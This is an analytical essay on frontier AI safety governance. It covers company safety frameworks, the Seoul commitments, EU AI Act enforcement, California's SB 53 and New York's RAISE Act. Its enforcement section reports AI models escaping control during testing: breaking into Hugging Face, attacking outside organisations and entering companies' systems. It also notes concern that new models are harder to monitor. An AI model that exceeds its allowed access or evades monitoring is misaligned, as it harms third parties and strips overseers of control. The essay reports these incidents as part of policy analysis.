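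Anthropic's change became a public controversy again on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading publicly, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using safety to attract investors while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers specifically cited the decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause.

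*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. They included the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible. Co-founders of other AI companies, including Hugging Face and xAI, also signed. The range of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic extends beyond people who want a pause.

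The word "quietly" describes the March 2025 revision fairly well, but it is unfair to the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The statement focuses on Anthropic even though its main competitors have weakened similar pledges. The organisers justify this by saying that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

### Whether the Seoul text allows weakening

The Seoul commitments allow signatories' approaches to "evolve", provided that the signatories publish the changes and their reasons. Signatories did not promise to make their frameworks stricter, so a company can weaken its framework without automatically breaking the agreement. Anthropic met the publication requirement for its decision on pauses, but it is not clear that it did so for everything in the rewrite. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy for the removal of radiological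 and nuclear risks and of references to cyber operations.

The signatories justified this flexibility by citing "the evolving state of the science", according to AGORA's copy. That reason clearly covers Anthropic's difficulties with biological testing, but not the behaviour of competitors, which is not a scientific finding.

Commitment IV is a greater obstacle because it is part of the Seoul text, which no company can edit. It commits signatories not to develop or deploy a model with unmanageable risks. Anthropic's current policy would allow it to acknowledge that a model poses a high risk in absolute terms and proceed because competitors pose a similar one. Anthropic could argue that this is consistent with Seoul, since signatories may define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", which might include competitors' models. That interpretation seems strained, because the thresholds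 are supposed to mark intolerable risks, which remain intolerable even if another company also creates them.

Nobody is responsible for settling the question. Signatories do not need approval from the British or South Korean government before revising their frameworks, and the text has no procedure for objecting to a revision. The UK government last updated its page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, to add signatories. The minister Feryal Clark said that signatories should "stand by their agreements" seven months before Anthropic's rewrite. There is no known public response to that rewrite from either sponsoring government, though officials may have responded privately.

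### Revisions under the EU code

A signatory to the safety chapter of the EU code can also rewrite its framework, but the code still applies to the new version. The company must record how and why it changed the framework, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. A company that stopped assessing the risk of cyberattacks, for example, would no longer meet the code, because that is one of the four risks every signatory must assess. The AI Office can respond using its powers to enforce the AI Act.

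The protection is incomplete because each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A signatory could loosen its criteria while keeping all the required headings, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the revised framework was still adequate. But unlike the Seoul sponsors, the office receives the new text and has a standard to compare it with.

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to binding rules by writing documents separate from their voluntary frameworks. Anthropic addresses European and American legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework, so a change to its better-known scaling policy does not necessarily affect its legal obligations. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers harmful manipulation and nuclear and radiological risks, as the law requires. Applying its own criteria, OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its voluntary framework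 in 2025 and stopped fully tracking nuclear and radiological risks there.

This arrangement also makes it harder for the public to see which promises matter. Critics may attack a voluntary policy change that has no legal effect, or miss an important change to the compliance document because fewer people read it.

### Learning and retreat

The case for letting companies revise their frameworks easily is strong when the reasons for revision are scientific. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were essentially chat programs, and it would be foolish to keep a poor test because a government document indirectly refers to it. Freezing company frameworks in 2023 would also have prevented useful additions such as reports on internal models. But even if rules need to change quickly, it does not follow that the company bound by them should be able to relax them on its own.

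If companies had to give notice before weakening their safety frameworks, outsiders could more easily tell whether a change reflected new knowledge or a retreat from earlier commitments. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its framework no later than the day it takes effect, which may leave no time for objections. A month or two of notice, with deleted promises listed beside new ones, would have revealed the March 2025 change before it took effect. Companies could still make urgent improvements immediately.

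A separate safeguard should prevent a company from relaxing a requirement just as its next model is about to trigger it. A model already in training could remain subject to the old rules unless the new ones were stricter. If the old test was faulty, the company could publish the evidence and ask an independent evaluator to confirm it. When its biological tests gave ambiguous results, Anthropic set a good example by applying the stricter safeguards while it looked for better evidence.

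Someone without a commercial stake should also approve any weakening of a company's framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can already approve or reject outside reviewers, so giving it a veto over weaker commitments would be a fairly small step. The veto would still be an internal check, and other developers would need an equivalent.

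None of these safeguards would solve the problem of a careless competitor. Solving it requires a minimum standard that companies cannot lower by citing each other's behavior. Anthropic accepts much of this argument in its own policy, where it writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided whether their safety arguments were adequate.

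## How voluntary texts gained legal force

The EU, California and New York have each passed a law that sets minimum duties for large developers, and these duties apply regardless of what competitors do. The EU wrote broad duties into the AI Act and lets companies use a voluntary code to show that they meet them. California and New York made the safety framework itself a legal requirement.

### What signing the EU code does

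The AI Act's safety duties bind every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the code. If a signatory promised to test a new model for hacking ability and then released it untested, it could not be fined for breaking the code itself. But the AI Office could treat the missing test as evidence that the company had failed in its duty under the Act to assess systemic risks, and the Commission could fine it for that failure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

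The code acquired this role on 1 August 2025, when the AI Office and the AI Board published assessments finding it adequate. Providers now have two ways to show compliance, and the Act allows for a third.

| Route | What the company must show | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the code | That it does what the code asks | Simpler supervision, and possibly a lower fine if something goes wrong |
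| Stay outside | That its own methods are an adequate alternative | Freedom to choose its methods, at the price of more requests for information |
| Follow a harmonised standard | That it meets the standard | A legal presumption that it complies |

The third route, following a harmonised standard, is stronger because it creates a presumption of compliance, so the regulator must show that the company has nevertheless broken the law. Signatories to the code get no such presumption, and the Commission judges their compliance case by case. But no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, so the code is the best protection available.

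The code also affects companies that don't sign it. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that they compare their own measures with those in the code and explain the differences. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore have to describe its safety work in the code's terms.

The Commission could go further and give the code "general validity" across the EU. The Act does not spell out what this would mean. On one interpretation, the code would become the only accepted way to comply, even for companies that had not signed it.

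### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A procedural regulation followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how providers must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings.

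The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the office asked about copyright, questioning more than 30 providers that had not published the compulsory summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not replying.

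These subjects include protecting model weights from theft, which was the third White House commitment. Three years later, a regulator could demand proof of that protection. The subjects also include external evaluation, a duty that Microsoft had asked the code's chairs to make optional.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so this is an informed interpretation and not official policy. If it is right, the office already uses the code as a reference for companies that never signed it.

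The new powers came just after several companies had lost control of models during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

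On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November, according to the account relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

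On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had announced no proceedings as of 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Any case would be legally difficult because the Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research. The Commission's guidelines support the broader reading because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, long before release. If those lawyers are right, the parts of the code that cover development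 would have no more legal force than the Seoul commitments, at least for models that a company never puts on the market.

The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Of its 140 staff, 40 dealt with AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, a report from before the enforcement powers took effect. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results. The reliance on self-declaration seems to me a more serious weakness than the shortage of staff, since an office that cannot repeat a company's tests must largely trust its results.

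### Who interprets the code

The code contains many terms that someone has to define in practice, such as "similarly safe" models, "qualified" evaluators and "proportionate" safeguards. A company that failed to get a duty removed in 2025 could still try to make it easier to meet through the guidance.

The AI Office chaired the first meeting of the signatories' task force on 30 January 2026. The task force's duties include advising the office on technical developments, contributing to guidance documents and supporting compliance tools for all three chapters, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 16 February 2026* (2026). Companies that have to follow the code thus help to explain what it means. It makes sense to consult them because they are the first to discover which instructions are unclear. But only providers can sign the code, so the task force has the same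 imbalance as the provider workshops.

The public evidence does not show that the task force has weakened anything, and two pieces of guidance from October 2026 seem fairly demanding.

The code lets a company do without external evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, so this exemption depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office drafted a system for scoring evaluators' skills and independence, and presented it in July to experts from 19 organisations chosen mainly for their experience in testing models. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office says that evaluators should be free from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. It calls these its current views, which may change.

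Strict criteria could backfire, because the fewer evaluators qualify, the more easily a company can report that it could not find one. For instance, METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, might be ineligible if the office counts its free use of developers' models as financial influence.

The European Commission published the other piece of guidance, a study of the code's eighth commitment, on 28 October. The commitment divides responsibility for risk inside a company into four parts: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. The study interprets the clause as a lawyer would interpret a statute, from its wording, context and purpose, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. Most of the companies that SaferAI scored had nothing on internal audit, the usual way to provide assurance. Although the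 study is not binding, its checklist could make that gap easy for a regulator to see.

Other groups also advise the Commission. In June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose work includes systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work in academia, and according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, their declarations of interest are public. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. An Advisory Forum has 174 members from industry, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*. In November the forum elected two chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office and one from a Portuguese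 AI company. The forum advises on the whole Act, whereas the signatories' task force deals only with the code.

So the companies have a second chance to shape the text, and a third is coming, since the AI Office expects to review the code at least every two years. They have less leverage than in 2025, when the Commission needed their signatures, because it can now fine them. A signatory can still withdraw, but it would remain bound by the Act.

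### From promise to statute in California

California was the first American state to require safety frameworks by law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of their report, was also a vice-chair for the EU code. Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored the vetoed bill, built on the report in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

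SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The table shows how this duty developed from a company's policy.

| | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
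|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Anthropic | Signatories | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Every large frontier developer |
| Who sets the thresholds | Anthropic | Each company | Each company, for at least four named risks | Each company |
| When to hold back a model | If protections are not ready | If no safeguard keeps risk below the threshold | If risk is unacceptable under the company's own criteria | Only if the company's framework says so |
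| Who can read it | The public | The public, with exceptions | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions |
| How to change it | Board approval | Publish the change and the reasons | Notify the AI Office within five business days | Publish material changes and the reasons within 30 days |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

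California legislators kept the sequence of thresholds, tests and safeguards in SB 53, and still let companies fill it in. A developer's framework must describe how it defines its thresholds, but the state does not set any. The law also covers familiar risks, namely catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These must result from weapons of mass destruction, from cyberattacks or other serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model escaping control. SB 53 does not include discrimination or persuasion among these risks.

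The statute's biggest omission is the Seoul promise to stop if a model's risks prove unmanageable, and on this point it is weaker than the voluntary text. Legislators also removed a requirement, in a July 2025 version of the bill, for annual independent audits from 2030. The final text only requires companies to describe how they use third parties and to report how far outside evaluators were involved in testing a model, which is close to what companies had promised at Seoul.

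Legislators added several things that companies had never promised in this form. Large developers must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they release it, which closes the gap that Google used with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. The act also protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The EU chairs had dropped a separate commitment on that subject.

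Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing that it would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. In August 2025, OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. If he and the legislators had agreed, developers could have satisfied California's rules by signing a code that the companies had helped write. SB 53 has a much narrower version of this, which allows the state to accept an equivalent federal procedure for reporting incidents.

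### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It too required a published safety protocol, but it would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

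SB 53 had become a reference text within three months. The New York ban is the clearest example in either state of a rule that would have taken a decision away from developers, because a court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the company's own framework accepted it. Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the bill, but the change doesn't prove industry capture, because Hochul also had an ordinary reason to want the same rules in both states.

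### Technical standards

Standards could eventually replace the code in the EU. SB 53 already requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The last category could well include guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers fund and run.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the AI Act. Its members are national standards organisations, which send experts whose employers usually pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that just over half of the roughly 140 participants it could identify worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten for civil society. The committee has concentrated on high-risk uses of AI, not general-purpose models.

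The main international committee, SC 42, belongs jointly to the standards organisations ISO and IEC, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Countries vote there, but companies again supply many of the experts. The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

If the Commission requested a standard for frontier models, the companies might have more influence over it than they had over the code, because standards committees work by consensus. The standard would also protect companies better, because those that followed it would be presumed to comply with the law.

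### What the law changed

There is a strong case that law gave real force to company practices on disclosure. Under the Seoul commitments, Mistral and Zhipu could miss the deadline for a framework without consequence. In California, a large developer would risk a penalty for doing the same or for breaking its own framework. In the EU, OpenAI and Anthropic must now answer questions they could previously decline.

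The opposing view is that legislators turned the companies' own choices into the legal standard. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the discretion the AI Act leaves to providers and industry's role in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. The table above supports them on the most important point, since the company sets the thresholds in every column.

The law fixes the form of a safety framework, but companies can still change much of its content. A Californian developer that finds a threshold inconvenient can raise it and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. It then has to comply with the looser version. The penalty for breaking a promise may encourage vagueness, because a company that promises a particular test by a particular date is easier to prosecute than one that promises to test "as appropriate".

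The EU has a better remedy for this than the American states, because the AI Office can reject a framework whose criteria for acceptable risk are too loose. There is no public sign that it has done so. Its first requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and a company could satisfy all of them even if its risk thresholds were far too high.

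## The case for basing international standards on developers' practice

Even where the law now requires a safety framework, companies still set their own risk thresholds. Some critics see this as a defect to fix. Others think international standards should start from what developers already do, for several reasons, some much stronger than others.

### Expertise and feasibility

Developers have information about their models that nobody else has, such as training methods and internal test results. They are also the first to notice when a test stops working, as Anthropic did when its models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues from experience in aviation and nuclear power that voluntary industry bodies can use this expertise without overburdening companies.

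The same advantage makes companies' influence harder to check. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which is true of frontier AI. An official who cannot test a company's account of what is possible has to accept it or guess. Birhane and colleagues found news reports in which opponents of regulation argued that lawmakers misunderstand technology and that companies "are better placed to uncover problems".

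Governments can hire people to check developers' work. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government, and this seems practical, since the UK's AI Security Institute has 250 employees, according to Torchio and Goodger. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that other groups, as well as AI companies, could capture a central regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all lose income to AI, and might use a regulator to protect themselves.

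Ball's argument is a good reason not to exclude developers from drafting, but it does not show that they should decide how much risk is acceptable. Measuring whether a model helps a novice make a toxin takes technical skill, but deciding how much help is too much is a judgement about other people's safety, in which developers have no special expertise.

A second argument is that practices already in use are known to be feasible. Microsoft made a version of this argument when it complained that the EU code's second draft went well beyond existing norms on access for outside evaluators. RAND, which studied seven American security compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, offers independent support for the general concern. It warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. But it doubts that self-regulation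 is adequate, because companies compete and their approaches are inconsistent.

Nemitz and Oueslati think officials should discount most claims that a rule is unworkable, because companies tend to "complain, then comply". Google first said it could not handle requests under the EU's right to be forgotten, and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Carmakers have repeatedly protested against lower emission limits and then met them. Similarly, Microsoft asked the chairs of the EU code to make external assessment optional, and signed the code even though they did not.

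Some claims of infeasibility are still true. For instance, protecting model weights against the most capable states may currently be beyond any single company. Drafters therefore need evidence about each claim, and some of the best comes from comparing companies. Stelling and colleagues conclude that stronger commitments look feasible, because a company that copied the best existing provision on every subject would do far better than any company does now. A standard built from those provisions would also consist entirely of existing practice, so the feasibility argument supports asking for much more than most companies already do.

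### Comparison between companies

A common text lets outsiders ask every company the same questions. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies on 30 indicators only because all the companies had accepted nearly the same White House commitments. The Seoul promise had a similar effect. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that the companies publishing frameworks around the Paris summit all gave them different names. Most of the documents still covered similar subjects, so researchers could compare them.

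The industry has also worked on the shared vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a November 2024 paper on the components of safety frameworks and one on thresholds dated 7 February 2025, just before the summit. Later papers cover third-party assessments and incident reporting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) notes that proposals such as the EU code draw on both company frameworks and formal risk-management standards, usually without explaining how the two relate. The Initiative thinks explaining this clearly would help countries align their rules.

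Frameworks with similar headings can still have very different contents. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the arrangement as self-referential, since each company defines safety for itself, assesses its own work and decides what the results mean. The first three frameworks already had different thresholds for biological weapons, so two companies that both report a model as below the threshold may mean different things.

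The format at least makes omissions visible. Critics could show that Cohere's framework lacked thresholds for severe risks because Cohere had promised to include them. Comparing levels of risk would require more, perhaps a common test whose results every company must report in the same units, as carmakers report fuel consumption from a standard driving cycle. The companies' own frameworks include no such test, and a company with a poor result would have little reason to propose one.

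### Speed and shared wording

The G7 turned the White House pledges into an international code in about three months. Torchio and Goodger report that European standards bodies may need up to three years to write the technical standards for the AI Act, and a treaty would probably take at least as long. In 2023, when the Act was still years from taking effect, Margrethe Vestager argued for a voluntary code because it would be faster, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed.

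Drafters gained much of that speed by leaving difficult decisions to the companies. When 27 countries and the EU tried to make one of these decisions in 2024, by promising shared thresholds for severe risks, they missed their own deadline. Haste also favours organisations with large policy teams, a complaint that several observers made about the EU code.

A quickly written text can still be a sensible stopgap if something later replaces it. The companies that made the White House pledges promised to follow them until regulation covered the same issues. The Seoul commitments have no expiry date, so they could easily become permanent.

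The argument for shared wording is that it spares companies conflicting national rules. Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise rather critical of voluntary measures, count this as an advantage of such measures because companies can follow one approach in countries with different legal systems. OpenAI had the same aim when it asked California to accept adherence to the EU code as compliance with state rules. Shared wording also benefits the public. If a model breaks into another company's network, its developer may have to tell several governments, and engineers who spend the first day completing different forms have less time to stop the attack.

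Birhane and colleagues are more suspicious of complaints about inconsistent rules, which they found in 7 of their 100 news articles and treat as one of the narratives that people use to justify capture. One article presented local regulation as an obstacle to industry's efforts to understand regional languages and cultures. Harmonisation can also mean adopting the weaker rule, as when New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and moved closer to California's law.

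Countries could avoid this by sharing definitions, test methods and reporting forms while setting different limits. A shared text may even increase companies' legal risk. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that American courts could treat the EU code as the standard of reasonable care and find a company that ignored it negligent. Both advocate a strict code, and their argument is a prediction rather than settled law.

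### Whether a modest floor rises

Supporters often concede that the first version of a standard is weak but argue that governments can strengthen it later. Chatham House made this kind of case for the EU code in August 2025. It expected "future iterations" and thought regulators elsewhere could learn from the code's successes and failures. It called the drafting process "a playbook for democratically making decisions about AI". Torchio and Goodger similarly describe the code as an acceptable compromise and a first step.

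Unlike the other arguments, this one includes a prediction, so it can turn out to be wrong. Testing it requires deciding in advance what would count as success.

| Outcome | What one would observe | Example so far |
|---|---|---|
| The floor rises | A later text requires something that many of the companies were not doing, or takes a choice away from them | The EU code's deadlines for reporting incidents |
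| The floor freezes | Later texts repeat old duties although technology and the best practice have moved on | The Seoul text's repetition of all eight White House commitments |
| The floor sinks | A duty disappears, or companies loosen the content while keeping the headings | California's omission of the Seoul promise to stop |
| The floor becomes a ceiling | A government abandons a stricter rule to match the common text | New York's abandoned ban |

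Applying the same minimum standard to more companies, as happened when four more joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, would not count as progress. A longer document with more headings would not count either, unless it required different behaviour.

By this test the record is mixed. The Seoul promise to publish a framework shows that a voluntary text can raise the minimum standard, because several companies that had no framework then wrote one. The larger increases since then, on incident reporting and outside evaluation, came in texts backed by law. The minimum standard has hardly changed on the most important question, how much risk a company may accept, because every text leaves that decision largely to the company.

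There is reason to expect voluntary minimum standards to weaken. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one company weakens its standards, the others have a commercial incentive to follow. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without explanation, and that several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. Voluntary standards also do nothing about companies that don't adopt them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four ways of governing AI models in use, and argues that it mostly formalises what willing companies already do and so produces "a floor that binds only the signatories".

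Supporters can reply that these are objections to leaving a text voluntary, not to starting from company practice. The review of the EU code, due by 2027, will be a fair test of that reply. Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to require interim safety reports before a model's release, restore the protections for whistleblowers, name discrimination as a risk and extend the copyright rules beyond web crawling. If the office adopted even two of these over companies' objections, the supporters' argument would look much stronger. If it only updated the code to match what signatories were doing by then, the code would still require no more than companies already did, even if their practice had improved.

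### Nuclear operators' peer review

Nuclear power is a precedent for companies raising their own minimum safety standards. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at one another's plants. INPO inspects plants, collects best practices, and gives operators report cards and recommendations. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators around the world set up a counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), as a membership body rather than a treaty organisation, and it spread peer review internationally.

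INPO's standards go well beyond the legal minimum. Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% three decades later. These figures measure reliability, not safety, and INPO was probably not the only cause of the increase. International peer review also did not prevent the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

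*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the most useful account of why the system worked. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in emphasizing insurance, but several of the conditions in the paper are unrelated to insurance.

| Condition | American nuclear power | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | An accident at one plant damages every operator | Partly present, but developers compete for the same customers |
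| Inspection from outside the company | INPO teams visit plants and monitor their data | Partly present; the EU code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Shared incident data | Operators share data through INPO and, worldwide, through WANO | Partly present; the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 |
| A regulator that can stop operations | The NRC can revoke a licence | Present in the EU, where the Commission can restrict access to the market |
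| A financial cost for poor safety | The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and uses its inspections to set premiums | No close equivalent |

The conditions reinforced one another. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The leak would have been a much weaker threat without a regulator able to act on it. Trout also cites the argument that the industry keeps regulating itself partly because it fears stricter rules.

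Since 1975 American nuclear operators had been obliged to help cover one another's losses from a major accident, but this shared interest alone did not lead them to create an inspection body, which they did only after Three Mile Island. Trout hopes that AI developers will act before a comparable disaster and sees the Frontier Model Forum as a possible beginning, but thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. The Forum has published papers on incident reporting and outside assessments, but its members do not send inspectors into one another's laboratories.

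That may be harder to arrange for AI. In 1979 most American utilities served separate regions, so an inspector from another utility was rarely a rival. AI developers would open their most valuable secrets to direct competitors, and might also have to worry about antitrust law. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works, notes that critics often reject proposals based on nuclear power because the two fields differ so much. Inspectors from a public body or an independent organisation would not be rivals, but they would lack some of the expertise that makes peer review valuable.

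The nuclear system is also under strain. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. INPO was talking to several others, but some of the start-ups thought it was too early to commit. Nieh has defended a plan to reduce the NRC's own inspections, partly because the industry's safety culture is strong. That reasoning is risky if government oversight helped create the culture, and AI regulators could make the same mistake by treating a good company framework as a reason to inspect less.

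### Terms both camps could accept

The critics disagree about how closely governments should work with companies. Nemitz and Oueslati object to the privileged access of a few companies, not to the drafting method. Birhane and colleagues want a firmer separation, and cite advice from tobacco control that governments need binding rules for their dealings with industry. They count praise for "industry-led pledges and codes of conduct" among the narratives that accompany capture. But an argument can serve a company's interests and still be correct, and they did not test whether these narratives changed any rule. Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* describes industry interests that raise the alarm about capture to block regulation.

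Publishing drafting records should be the easiest reform to agree on. Officials would release each draft, the minutes of every meeting with a company, the drafters' interests and a short reason for each major change before the next deadline for comments. Companies could remove trade secrets. No EU legislation governs how the Commission develops codes of practice, and Torchio and Goodger want the Commission to write official guidelines. Chatham House has proposed a public report on how the EU code was made, covering which meetings should be open and how drafters can handle lobbying. Companies would also benefit, because a company that got a clause removed for a sound technical reason could prove it.

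Developers would probably resist public thresholds more. Companies would supply tests and data, and a public body would decide how much risk is too much. That body could start with biological weapons, where several companies already use roughly similar definitions, and adjust the threshold as tests improve. Ansari notes that authorities fighting money laundering recalibrate their reporting thresholds over time rather than fixing them in legislation. A careful developer would gain something from public thresholds, because a competitor could no longer gain an advantage over it by accepting more risk.

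Civil society groups, and countries without frontier developers, need funding as well as invitations to take part. A government could pay for a few full-time specialists in each working group and let the civil society groups choose them. Any company contributions should go into a public fund, so that no group depends on a particular developer. The specialists should have the same access to live meetings and new drafts as the companies, because even a well-funded group will have little influence if it sees the text last.

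Independent verification requires evaluators who do not rely on the developer for payment or future access. Companies could jointly fund a pool of evaluators, whom a public body would assign to each model. Deciding how much to publish is harder. INPO keeps its highly critical reviews private, which encourages operators to be frank, whereas Wang and colleagues want commitments that the public can verify. A reasonable compromise would be to keep technical details confidential but publish whether the company met each commitment. Ansari recommends following aviation in separating incident reports from legal liability, so that people are willing to report, and in keeping investigators independent of operators and regulators.

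Each text should also have a fixed review date. Changes to the shared text should require the same notice and outside approval that would guard against a company weakening its own framework. Developers could then still correct a bad test, but they would have to persuade someone else that it was bad.
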